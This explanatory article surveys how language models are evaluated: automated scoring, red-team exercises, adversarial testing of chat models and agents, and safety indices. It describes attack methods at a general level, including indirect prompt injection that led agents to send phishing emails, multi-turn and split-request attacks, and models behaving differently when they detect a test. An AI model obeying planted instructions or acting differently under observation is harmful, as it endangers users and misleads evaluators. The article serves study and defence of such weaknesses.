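# Red-Teaming, Adversarial Testing, Human Evaluation and Safety Evaluation of Language Models

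## What does automated scoring leave unmeasured?

Red-teaming, adversarial testing, human evaluation and safety evaluation are four ways of examining how a language model behaves. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks with other software. People mostly compare these models by published scores, most of which come from evaluation suites. An evaluation suite is a set of tests run together on a model and reported side by side or as one score. Every model gets the same prompts, and the outputs go through automated scoring, meaning that a program marks them.

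Suites of this kind mainly measure output quality, or how correct, relevant, complete and well written a response to an ordinary request is. They do this quickly and in the same way for every model. But a bank choosing a model also wants to know what happens when someone tries to abuse it, and whether staff work better with it than without it. A quality score provides little evidence on either point. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, recommends automated tests to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

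### From prompts to a score

In Inspect, evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), an evaluation has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains prompts, each with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. The solver gives each prompt to the model and collects the output. The simplest solver calls the model once, while others add tools or several turns of conversation. The scorer compares each output with its target, and people quote the average score over all prompts.

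The Intelligence Index is a current evaluation suite from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding evaluations, has 66 tasks that the model must complete by typing commands into a computer. The model attempts each task three times, and its score is the share of those 198 attempts that pass.

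Even the choice of averaging method affects the overall score. Suppose a suite has three coding tests and one reading test, and a model scores 90 on each coding test and 50 on reading. The plain mean is 80, but averaging within each subject first gives 70. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate? (2026)* compares both methods and notes that a simple average of raw scores may let some tasks dominate the total.

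### How programs mark answers

Answer matching is the simplest method. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* gives the example of a question about the capital of France with the target "Paris", where the output earns the point if it ends with the target. The rule is fast and anyone can check it. But it would fail the correct reply "Paris is the capital of France" because "Paris" isn't at the end, so test designers usually tell the model what form its answer must take.

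Code is usually scored with unit tests. If the task is to write a function that sorts dates, the scorer runs the function on several lists and passes it if the output is correct. The tests miss any flaw that those lists don't trigger.

Other scorers measure similarity to a reference text. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists BLEU and ROUGE as common formulas of this type for tasks such as translation. F1, one of the scorers in UK AISI's *Scorers*, is a simpler measure based on the words a reply shares with the reference. For example, the reference answer to the question of when people first landed on the Moon might be "in the summer of 1969". One of the two words in the correct reply "July 1969" occurs in the reference (a precision of 1/2), and the reply covers one of the reference's five words (a recall of 1/5), so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.29.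 The reply "in the summer of 1996" scores 0.8, although it is wrong by 27 years.

A classifier is a model built only to sort text into categories. Evaluators use classifiers to detect toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language, and the output is usually a number from 0 to 1. A toxicity classifier might give the reply "only an idiot would ask that" a score of 0.9.

Some questions have many good answers. UK AISI gives the example of advice on storing passwords, where the target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt. Simple text matching can hardly be used to check whether a paragraph of advice recommends that. The usual solution is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the output is good enough. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores (2026)*, the judge receives the question, the response and, where one exists, a reference answer. It must weigh correctness,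 completeness and overall quality, and return a single number with no explanation.

An LLM judge can only assess the material it is given. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, uses LLM judges to check submitted documents against a list of criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, the judge does not receive the source files that a document cites and is instructed to accept a citation that is present, specific and well formed. An invented reference in the right format could therefore pass the citation check.

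In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published tests, each with its own tasks and scoring rule) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. LLM judges have since become more common, and at least four of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index now use them for some of the scoring.

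The choice of scorer also influences what people decide to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a ten-member group of government bodies, warns that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, so they may measure a convenient proxy instead of what they care about. It advises them to decide deliberately whether to automate and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover red-teaming, studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of whether a model helps people do a task.

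### Four other kinds of evaluation

These kinds of evaluation differ from an output-quality suite, and from one another, in who chooses the inputs, who judges the outputs, and what counts as failure.

| Kind of evaluation | Who chooses the inputs | Who judges the outputs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of output quality | The test's designers, in advance | A program | A wrong, incomplete or poor answer to an ordinary request |
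| Red-teaming | People or programs who search freely and adapt to each reply | The searchers and later reviewers, often with a program's help | Any bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody listed beforehand |
| Adversarial testing | A stated kind of attacker, by a repeatable procedure | One rule, classifier, LLM judge or panel for all models | The attacker reaches a goal that the designers set beforehand |
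| Human evaluation | The designers, or the participants themselves | Raters, or a record of what people achieve with the system | A low rating, a lost comparison, or a user who does no better with the system |
| Safety evaluation, including toxicity | The designers, sometimes with attackers | A classifier, an LLM judge or raters | Harmful output, help with harm, or refusal of a harmless request |

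Red-teamers search for problems and typically produce a list of them. Adversarial testing is a measurement, and a second team can't repeat it without a threat model, which specifies who attacks, with what access and effort, and to what end. In human evaluation, people may score outputs, or they may use the system for a task while researchers record how they do. In safety evaluation, Liu and colleagues treat accuracy and fluency as necessary but not sufficient, because a well-written answer to a request for help with a crime is a failure.

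Practitioners do not use these terms consistently. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six industry exercises and a large body of research and found no agreement on the scope of red-teaming, its structure or its criteria for success. Some teams were subject experts with time to explore, others were crowd workers under time limits, and others were language models.

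The categories also overlap in practice. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, holds public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, these competitions supply the attacks for its own benchmarks, so a red-teaming exercise provides the material for an adversarial test. Some of the benchmarks concern chemical and biological weapons, which makes them safety evaluations too.

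Red-teaming, adversarial testing, human evaluation and safety evaluation are all partly automated now. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a Safety Index, which the company reports separately from its Intelligence Index. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. Slack, Wang and colleagues, at the evaluation company Scale AI, combine automated evaluations with both generalist and expert red-teamers and report finding new vulnerabilities more efficiently that way. Going "beyond automated scoring" can therefore still involve programs, but a fixed set of prompts and a program's scores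 are not enough, and somebody also has to search for new inputs, define an attacker, ask people, or decide what counts as harm.

A pilot by NIST (2025) shows how much an application's measured risk can depend on the testing method. NIST tested chat applications in three ways: with fixed prompts, with red-teamers who tried to make the applications break their rules, and with ordinary users who had an everyday task. Human annotators labelled the conversations, and the red-teamers and users also filled in questionnaires. NIST turned the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 with the fixed prompts, 3.55 with the red-teamers and 4.29 with ordinary users. A travel planner scored 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36.

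A meal planner showed the opposite pattern, scoring 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with users. Its eight fixed prompts were pointed, including a request for hamburgers as raw as possible, so a fixed set can find many problems if its designers know what to test for. The pilot is too small to rank the methods, and questionnaires counted toward the red-teaming and user scores but not the fixed-prompt score. It does show that the same application can look safe or risky depending on how it is tested. For all three applications, NIST's overall figure equals the highest of the three scores, so a good result by one method did not offset a bad one by another.

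### Average case and worst case

An output-quality suite usually lets good results outweigh bad ones, so its score describes how the model does on a typical prompt. Worst-case performance is how the model does on the input that causes the most trouble. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report mean accuracy when they are measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics when they are assessing risk.

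A model that fails on 10 of 10,000 fixed prompts scores 99.9%. But someone who wants the model to fail can search for those ten prompts. Once they find one, they can send it whenever they like, and if the failure repeats, the model will fail every time. Ordinary users will also encounter failures, roughly 1,000 in a million requests if their requests resemble the test prompts.

A single serious failure can have little effect on an average score, as the Intelligence Index shows. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5% of the index, has 657 tasks in simulated business software. Artificial Analysis gives zero for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must stay true. This penalizes one kind of harmful side effect, but a single violation lowers the model's index score by at most 5% of 1/657, less than a hundredth of a percentage point, however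 much damage it would have done to a real business.

Size makes the problem worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They assign each query *i* a probability *pᵢ* that an output will show the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one bad output from *n* queries, with one output each, is then

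1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

If each query had a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries would have about a 1% chance of showing it even once. A million queries would produce around ten cases.

Real risk is spread less evenly than that, since a few queries often account for most of it. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a bad output for every test query, including those that have not yet produced one, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably (2026)* notes that the forecast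 may be wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Attackers deliberately supply such inputs, which is a good reason to search for failures as well as calculate how many to expect.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity apply to every method here. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg each time the same person steps on it is reliable, but it lacks validity as a test of fitness because it measures weight. A scale that showed 64 kg, then 75, then 69 for the same person would be a poor guide even to weight, so a measurement needs some reliability before it can be valid.

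Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, to illustrate the steps from an ability to a score. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. Each step is an assumption that needs to be defended. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

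A test suite may also be valid for its own purpose but not support the conclusion a reader draws from it. The model that scored 99.9% may be excellent at ordinary requests, but its score would still be poor evidence that it withstands an attacker. For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that evaluators report capability and robustness separately rather than combining them in a single safety score.

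Safety tests also have validity problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may change its behaviour when the prompt contains hints of a test, which are unlikely in real use. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure how often that happens.

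## How is a red-team exercise run, and what does it find?

Red-teaming, the search for failures that a fixed test set would miss, is much older than language models.

### From war games to chatbots

Feffer and colleagues trace red-teaming back hundreds of years, to military and religious settings. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union against a "blue team" representing the United States. Computer security later adopted the practice, with the red team acting as an intruder. Anyone who can write a sentence can attack a chatbot, and the harm may be only text, so someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful.

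Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran the best-known early exercise on language models and described it in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). They paid 324 crowd workers, people who take small jobs online, to talk with Anthropic's models about any topic and draw out harmful replies. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic released them all so that others could use them to test their own models. The exercise also compared models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, it was harder to get harmful replies from the larger ones. Size made no clear difference for the other three types.

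In August 2023, the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas opened a similar exercise to its visitors. In short timed sessions, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models from different companies. The organisers concluded that the most successful approaches were hard to tell from ordinary prompt writing, which suggests that some users would run into the same failures without trying. Later that year, a US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times.

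### Planning the search

In October 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, released the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, a public procedure with eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The phases follow the course of a break-in. An exercise about hateful or dangerous text may not need all of them, but it also starts with a decision about scope.

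The scope of an exercise defines the system under test and the harms that matter. A written harm policy then sets out what the system must not do. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a large exercise at Google DeepMind, gave testers one rule of such a policy at a time and asked them to make the model break it. Microsoft keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, with severity levels for common security and content problems, so that its teams work from the same definitions. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and its testing grew by about half from the previous year.

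The next step is to define the threat model. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether the exercise should illustrate a few weaknesses, look for a broad range of them, or assess one in particular, and whether the testers' resources match the adversary's. A volunteer with half an hour and a chat window does not adequately represent a criminal group with months to work.

Whom to recruit depends largely on that choice. Crowd workers can produce thousands of conversations, but few could tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. In the year its report covers, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general red-teaming skills, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has also begun to recruit regional and language specialists because, as Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through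 global AI red teaming* argues, no single internal team can supply all the expertise that the most serious failures require. The same programme gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. For harms aimed at particular groups, the relevant experts may be members of those groups, so Google DeepMind recruited testers and annotators by gender and ethnicity.

The organisers must also decide how much access to give testers. Most use an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts, so they see what a customer would see. Some experts receive a version without safeguards. Failures in that version show what the model itself can produce, whereas a failure in the finished product also shows that the safeguards didn't stop it.

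When the target is a whole application, the testers first have to learn how it is put together. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the OWASP manual, in the manual's July draft testers gather clues about the underlying model and its defences, then map every point where an outsider could reach or influence the system. For an email assistant, those points would include the user's messages and every email a stranger sends to the inbox.

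### The attack sessions

In *STAR*, a program assembled each tester's instructions from up to five parameters. The parameters specified the rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate (such as looking up information) and sometimes a demographic group to target. The tester chose a topic before starting. Weidinger and colleagues encouraged 10 to 15 turns of conversation but let testers decide when to stop, and the average was 16.4 turns. In January 2024, 227 testers produced 8,360 conversations.

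Other exercises use very different time limits and incentives. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers paid testers a fixed amount, some offered prizes, and some appealed to testers' wish to make AI safer.

An attack on an agent, a model that takes actions through other software, may cause harm beyond a bad reply. Under the OWASP draft, testers check whether the attack still has an effect after the conversation ends, for example by corrupting the agent's memory, and whether it can make the agent take actions that should be off limits. They then work out which data the attack exposed and how far the damage would spread.

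Testers need a record of all this, including the complete conversation, the exact model version and the safeguards that were switched on. Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, so a screenshot of a shocking answer is hard to investigate without these details. The testers in *STAR* also labelled their own conversations afterwards, noting whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, but these labels were not final.

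### Deciding what counts as a failure

Two annotators who had not taken part in the conversation then read it. Each rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained the rating in writing. If the ratings were two or more points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and explanation. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three judgements so that later readers could see what the dispute was about. They used medical professionals for medical rules, fact-checkers for rules on public information, and members of the targeted group for most conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. A total of 308 people worked as annotators or arbitrators, more than had attacked the model.

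Cybersecurity makes the judgement harder, since defenders and criminals ask for the same tools. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how Scale AI handles this. Scale sells such testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious and that its method works. Still, the method is sensible. Graders first score the user's request from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous answer would make the same prompt look more malicious and seeing a harmless one would make it look innocent.

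The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a victim, while someone who receives working code only has to find a victim. The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. When a model writes a working scanner, a program that looks for weak points in other software, Scale rates the finding medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. The graders also score the conversation as a whole, because attackers may split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

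In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed model from the leading developers stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. An LLM judge applied a single rule instead of the two-score method, counting a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The percentages therefore don't separate critical violations from borderline ones. Each test was a single message, although Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

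### Report, fix and retest

The report has to give engineers enough detail to reproduce each failure and show managers how much it matters. The OWASP draft called for reproducible scoring at this stage, including the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. It then called for pairing each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and turning successful attacks into regression tests, which run again whenever the system changes. Without these tests, a later update could reintroduce the vulnerability unnoticed.

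Microsoft describes how it tested MAI-Image-1, a model that generates images from text. The team identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. They first tested the model without filters and, as expected, it produced some harmful images. They then turned on filters for prompts and images and ran their own sets of adversarial prompts. A few mild or ambiguous cases still got through, so the team added more detectors and tested again on a public benchmark.

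A separate review of child safety then found that the model could put children into a picture when nobody had asked for them, for instance when asked for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. When the successor model was ready in spring 2026, reviewers checked more than 2,000 of its images and found a few ambiguous ones, with no pattern.

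The example shows the whole cycle, but an outsider can check little of it. Microsoft describes the remaining problems as "a very small number of images" and gives no count, so a reader can't tell how much each fix helped.

### What the search produces

Red-teaming is best at finding failures like the trampoline case, which a list of forbidden requests would probably not have included. One well-documented conversation showing such a failure is an existence proof, meaning it proves that the failure can happen, and it is enough to start work on a fix.

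A red-team exercise seldom measures how often a model gives harmful replies in ordinary use. Suppose fifty testers hold 1,000 conversations and 300 of them end in a harmful reply. If most testers found the same weakness early and kept repeating it, those 300 conversations may amount to a single discovery, and the 30% figure would not show how often ordinary users meet harmful replies. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd workers with little time returned to the same risk area because it was easy, so harder areas could go untested.

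Some findings come from people's knowledge of a language or a place. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts. One described asking a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his eyesight, with a sarcastic remark about going blind sooner, while the Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and could use the phone freely. Another, who worked abroad, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country.

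The interviews also show two ways of organising what testers find. One researcher fixed 22 categories of risk before the sessions began. Another read real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and then grouped them into six types. Setting categories in advance makes it easier to compare two exercises, but may leave no place for a harm that nobody expected. Categories drawn up afterwards can include such a harm, but they depend more on the researcher's own interpretation.

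### What different exercises looked for

Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own exercise with samples from the Anthropic and DEF CON exercises, and with real conversations that users of a Google system had flagged because the model did something undesirable. A program sorted the texts into twenty groups by similarity of meaning, and reviewers named each group. The table gives the three largest groups in each sample, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

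| Sample | Largest group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts (21%) | Creative writing and sexual content (16%) | Crime (15%) |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and questions about AI training (18%) | Personal and financial data (13%) | Passwords and security (12%) |
| *STAR*, 2024 | Gender and race bias (25%) | Racism (16%) | Medical and wellness topics (14%) |
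| Conversations flagged by users | Advice and recommendations (30%) | Software and image analysis (13%) | Refusals and questions about AI training (11%) |

No theme is among the top three in more than one of the exercises. The testers in *STAR* had instructions to look for bias, so this difference doesn't show that models had a crime problem in 2022 and a racism problem in 2024. *STAR* describes its coverage as comparatively broad, based on a visual inspection of a map of the conversations, but its largest group holds a bigger share of the sample than the largest group in either of the other exercises. The method clearly gave the organisers control over what was tested. Testers kept to the area the organisers assigned and spread their attacks fairly evenly across demographic groups, except for a few, such as non-binary people, for which the organisers could not recruit enough testers.

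The most surprising row is the bottom one, advice and recommendations, which made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but about 1% of *STAR* and roughly half a percent of each of the other two exercises. Some of those users may have been complaining about poor answers rather than harmful ones, which red-teamers were not looking for. Even so, three exercises with thousands of conversations included very few on the subject users flagged most.

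### How people and instructions shape the findings

*STAR* also tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. Half the attacks on a demographic group came from its own members and half from outsiders, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Among annotators, members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. For both rules together, the paper gives the insiders' figure as 45% but reports the outsiders' as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

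The annotators' written reasons help explain the difference. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the user said something offensive and the model did not challenge it, and they gave the model more credit for a refusal or a disclaimer. A team with no members of the affected group might therefore report fewer failures from the same attacks.

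Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested whether red-teaming instructions produce a framing effect, the psychological term for people responding differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy), each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. A language model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers ran these against five target models. After removing technical failures, they had 20,812 results, which an LLM judge scored.

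More specific instructions did not reliably raise the success rate. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific, and for loss of autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific. One explanation is that a model is more likely to refuse a request that names a severe physical harm than a vague one. On the largest target model, the broadest instructions on physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific only 5.3%.

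Instructions that included examples of attacks had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). These results are weaker evidence than the ones on detail, because the researchers did not add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. The five original texts already differed in whether they included them, and differed in other ways too.

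Moving to another area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and moving to another target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Both numbers are rough because the study covered only three areas and five models. If they are close, a report of few failures may reflect the area of harm tested almost as much as the model. The main patterns appeared again when a stronger commercial model served as attacker or as target. However, no human testers took part, and people may respond differently to a long briefing or a worked example.

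Existing prompt collections shape findings in a similar way. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, ten of whom reused prompts written by others and so adopted those writers' idea of harm. One interviewee noticed that a popular collection listing more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Another threw out 100 copyright prompts from a different collection because he disagreed with the labels. Someone who chose mainly prompts about illegal activity explained that fake news about celebrities was less severe. That ranking is defensible, but readers of the eventual score would not know that someone had made it.

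Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied single messages rather than longer conversations. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one pointed out that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making a poison gas were accurate. Most interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so these figures describe academic practice, which clearly differs from Microsoft's work with its eight specialist partners.

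### Scope and reporting since 2024

Readers of a red-team report need to know how the exercise was designed, because the results depend heavily on the design, but in 2024 they often could not find out. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red-teaming is and no standard for reporting it. Organisers had published examples of the harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises examined, and only Anthropic had released its full set of attacks. Organisers usually disclosed costs for crowd workers but not for experts. Some had good reasons to withhold details, since information about a national security risk could help an attacker. Feffer and colleagues still concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that provides little actual protection.

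Their remedy was a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions include which version of the model the team will test, why the team chose to target one weakness over others, what biases the team's make-up may introduce, who will see the report, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

Later guidance has filled in much of the procedure. OWASP (2025) announced a first guide in January 2025, covering weaknesses in the model and the software around it, and its 2026 manual added the eight phases. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) comes with a practical annex and a supplement of sample documents for organisers to adapt, which directly addresses the reporting problem. The procedures also follow the same broad order. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, for example, starts with objectives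 and scope, then covers the system and its likely threats before moving to attacks.

Two exercises that follow the same steps may not be comparable, because organisers can choose different harms, testers and time limits. The guidance is also voluntary. Shared methods were still under development in May 2026, when Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) joint work with the US government on more systematic and reproducible adversarial assessments, including common datasets and workflows.

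Reporting of red-team exercises has improved less than the way they are run. In November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues were still finding publications that mentioned red-teaming without describing the testers' instructions. They argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing those instructions. Where publishing the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest that organisers describe the instructions instead, for example how specific they were, whether they defined harm, and how much time and what incentives testers had.

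## What does adversarial testing add to red-teaming?

Red-teaming looks for unknown failures. Adversarial testing adds a measure of how well a system resists a specified attacker, using a procedure that others can repeat. The distinction is useful, but many authors treat the two terms as synonyms. In October 2026, for example, Gray Swan's *Latest News* described a new "adversarial testing experience" that makes "AI red teaming" more accessible.

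Suppose a red-teamer gets a bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance. The bank patches the assistant and wants to know whether the new version is harder to attack. Repeating the original conversation would show little, since the patch may cover only that wording. The bank would learn more by defining an attacker (say, a customer with a chat window and twenty messages), collecting many attacks with the same goal, and running them against both versions. If 60 of 400 attacks succeed against the old version and 12 against the new one, the attack success rate has fallen from 15% to 3%.

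Those figures apply to one attacker and one goal. The same customer might succeed more often with a different goal, and the test would not show this. Adversarial testing therefore depends on red-teaming to find out which attackers and goals are worth testing.

### From altered images to hijacked agents

Adversarial testing comes largely from research on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. In 2013 and 2014, researchers reported that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Others proposed defences, which usually did well in their inventors' tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences published at top conferences then regularly failed against variants of simple, known attacks. The lesson was that a defence needs testing by someone who knows how it works and is trying to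 beat it.

Language researchers later applied the idea to questions written by people, who could see a model's answers and kept revising their questions until the model got one wrong. The questions that one model got wrong became a fixed test for later models. Marking was easy because each question had a right answer. Chat models' replies can't be marked that way, so *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark for attacks on such models, also specifies a standard judge.

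When Gray Swan opened its competition platform, the Arena, in September 2024, most AI applications were still chatbots. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants got past some models' safeguards within minutes, and past the best-guarded ones usually within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and the competitions have moved on to agents. In a month-long challenge with UK AISI in spring 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. About 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of another agent competition, in which contestants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model.

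### Choosing the attacker

An attacker can be fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, every model receives the same stored attacks, which takes little work and is easy to repeat. An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt after each refusal, or studies the defence beforehand and designs an attack for it. The inputs then differ from model to model, so testers have to hold the attacker's goals, method and resources constant instead. A program can repeat such a procedure fairly closely, but people can't because they learn as they go and share what works.

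FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used a mostly fixed test for the AI Security Leaderboard it released in July 2026. The leaderboard compares models from several companies because, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues, an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI ran about 1,500 attacks, assembled mainly from public ones, against four leading closed models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them, while hundreds worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said this was not the hardest possible test, because the attacks did not adapt to refusals. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that Grok and Gemini are vulnerable than that the other two models are secure.

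Testers also decide how much the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- The attacker has the whole model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output.
- The attacker can only send inputs, but sees the scores that the model assigns to possible outputs.
- The attacker sees only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does.

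The last level suits a model that a company runs on its own servers, and the first suits an open-weight model.

A test may use single messages or whole conversations, in which the attacker can build on earlier replies. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares the two formats on 15 models and finds that some fail more often in conversations and others on single messages. Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends manually reviewing any model whose two failure rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. It also notes that three widely used safety benchmarks (HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM) use only single messages.

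Attackers have more ways to manipulate an agent than a chat model. In indirect prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a web page or forum post that the agent will read during a task. The victim is often the user. NIST found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading US models, and in some cases the hijacked DeepSeek models sent phishing emails or ran malware. Testers can often judge whether an attack succeeded more easily than in chat, because they can check whether the agent took the harmful action, such as sending a phishing email. But the test is harder to build, because the agent needs a realistic system in which it can do no real damage. Kahn reports that Gray Swan builds simulated environments, has outsiders check whether an agent could escape from them, and monitors the agents during the contest.

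The attempt budget limits how many times the attacker may try. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on models from 2025 and found that Anthropic gave success rates for campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI gave them for a single attempt. Allowing more attempts can greatly increase the success rate. In one set of coding tests, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten.

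Testers can also express the budget in money or computing time. FAR.AI calculated that finding each working attack on its two weaker models cost less than $300 in usage fees. Nasr and colleagues prefer to give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different threats. A company worried about casual misuse might be content to make attacks expensive, while a safeguard against biological weapons has to withstand well-funded attackers.

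### Why a fixed set goes stale

The attacks in a fixed set were usually chosen because they worked on earlier models, and developers can train new models to refuse them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and it succeeded more often than human red-teamers did. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6, which made prompt injections substantially less successful. Training a model on attacks is useful, but those attacks are then no longer a fair test of how it would handle new ones.

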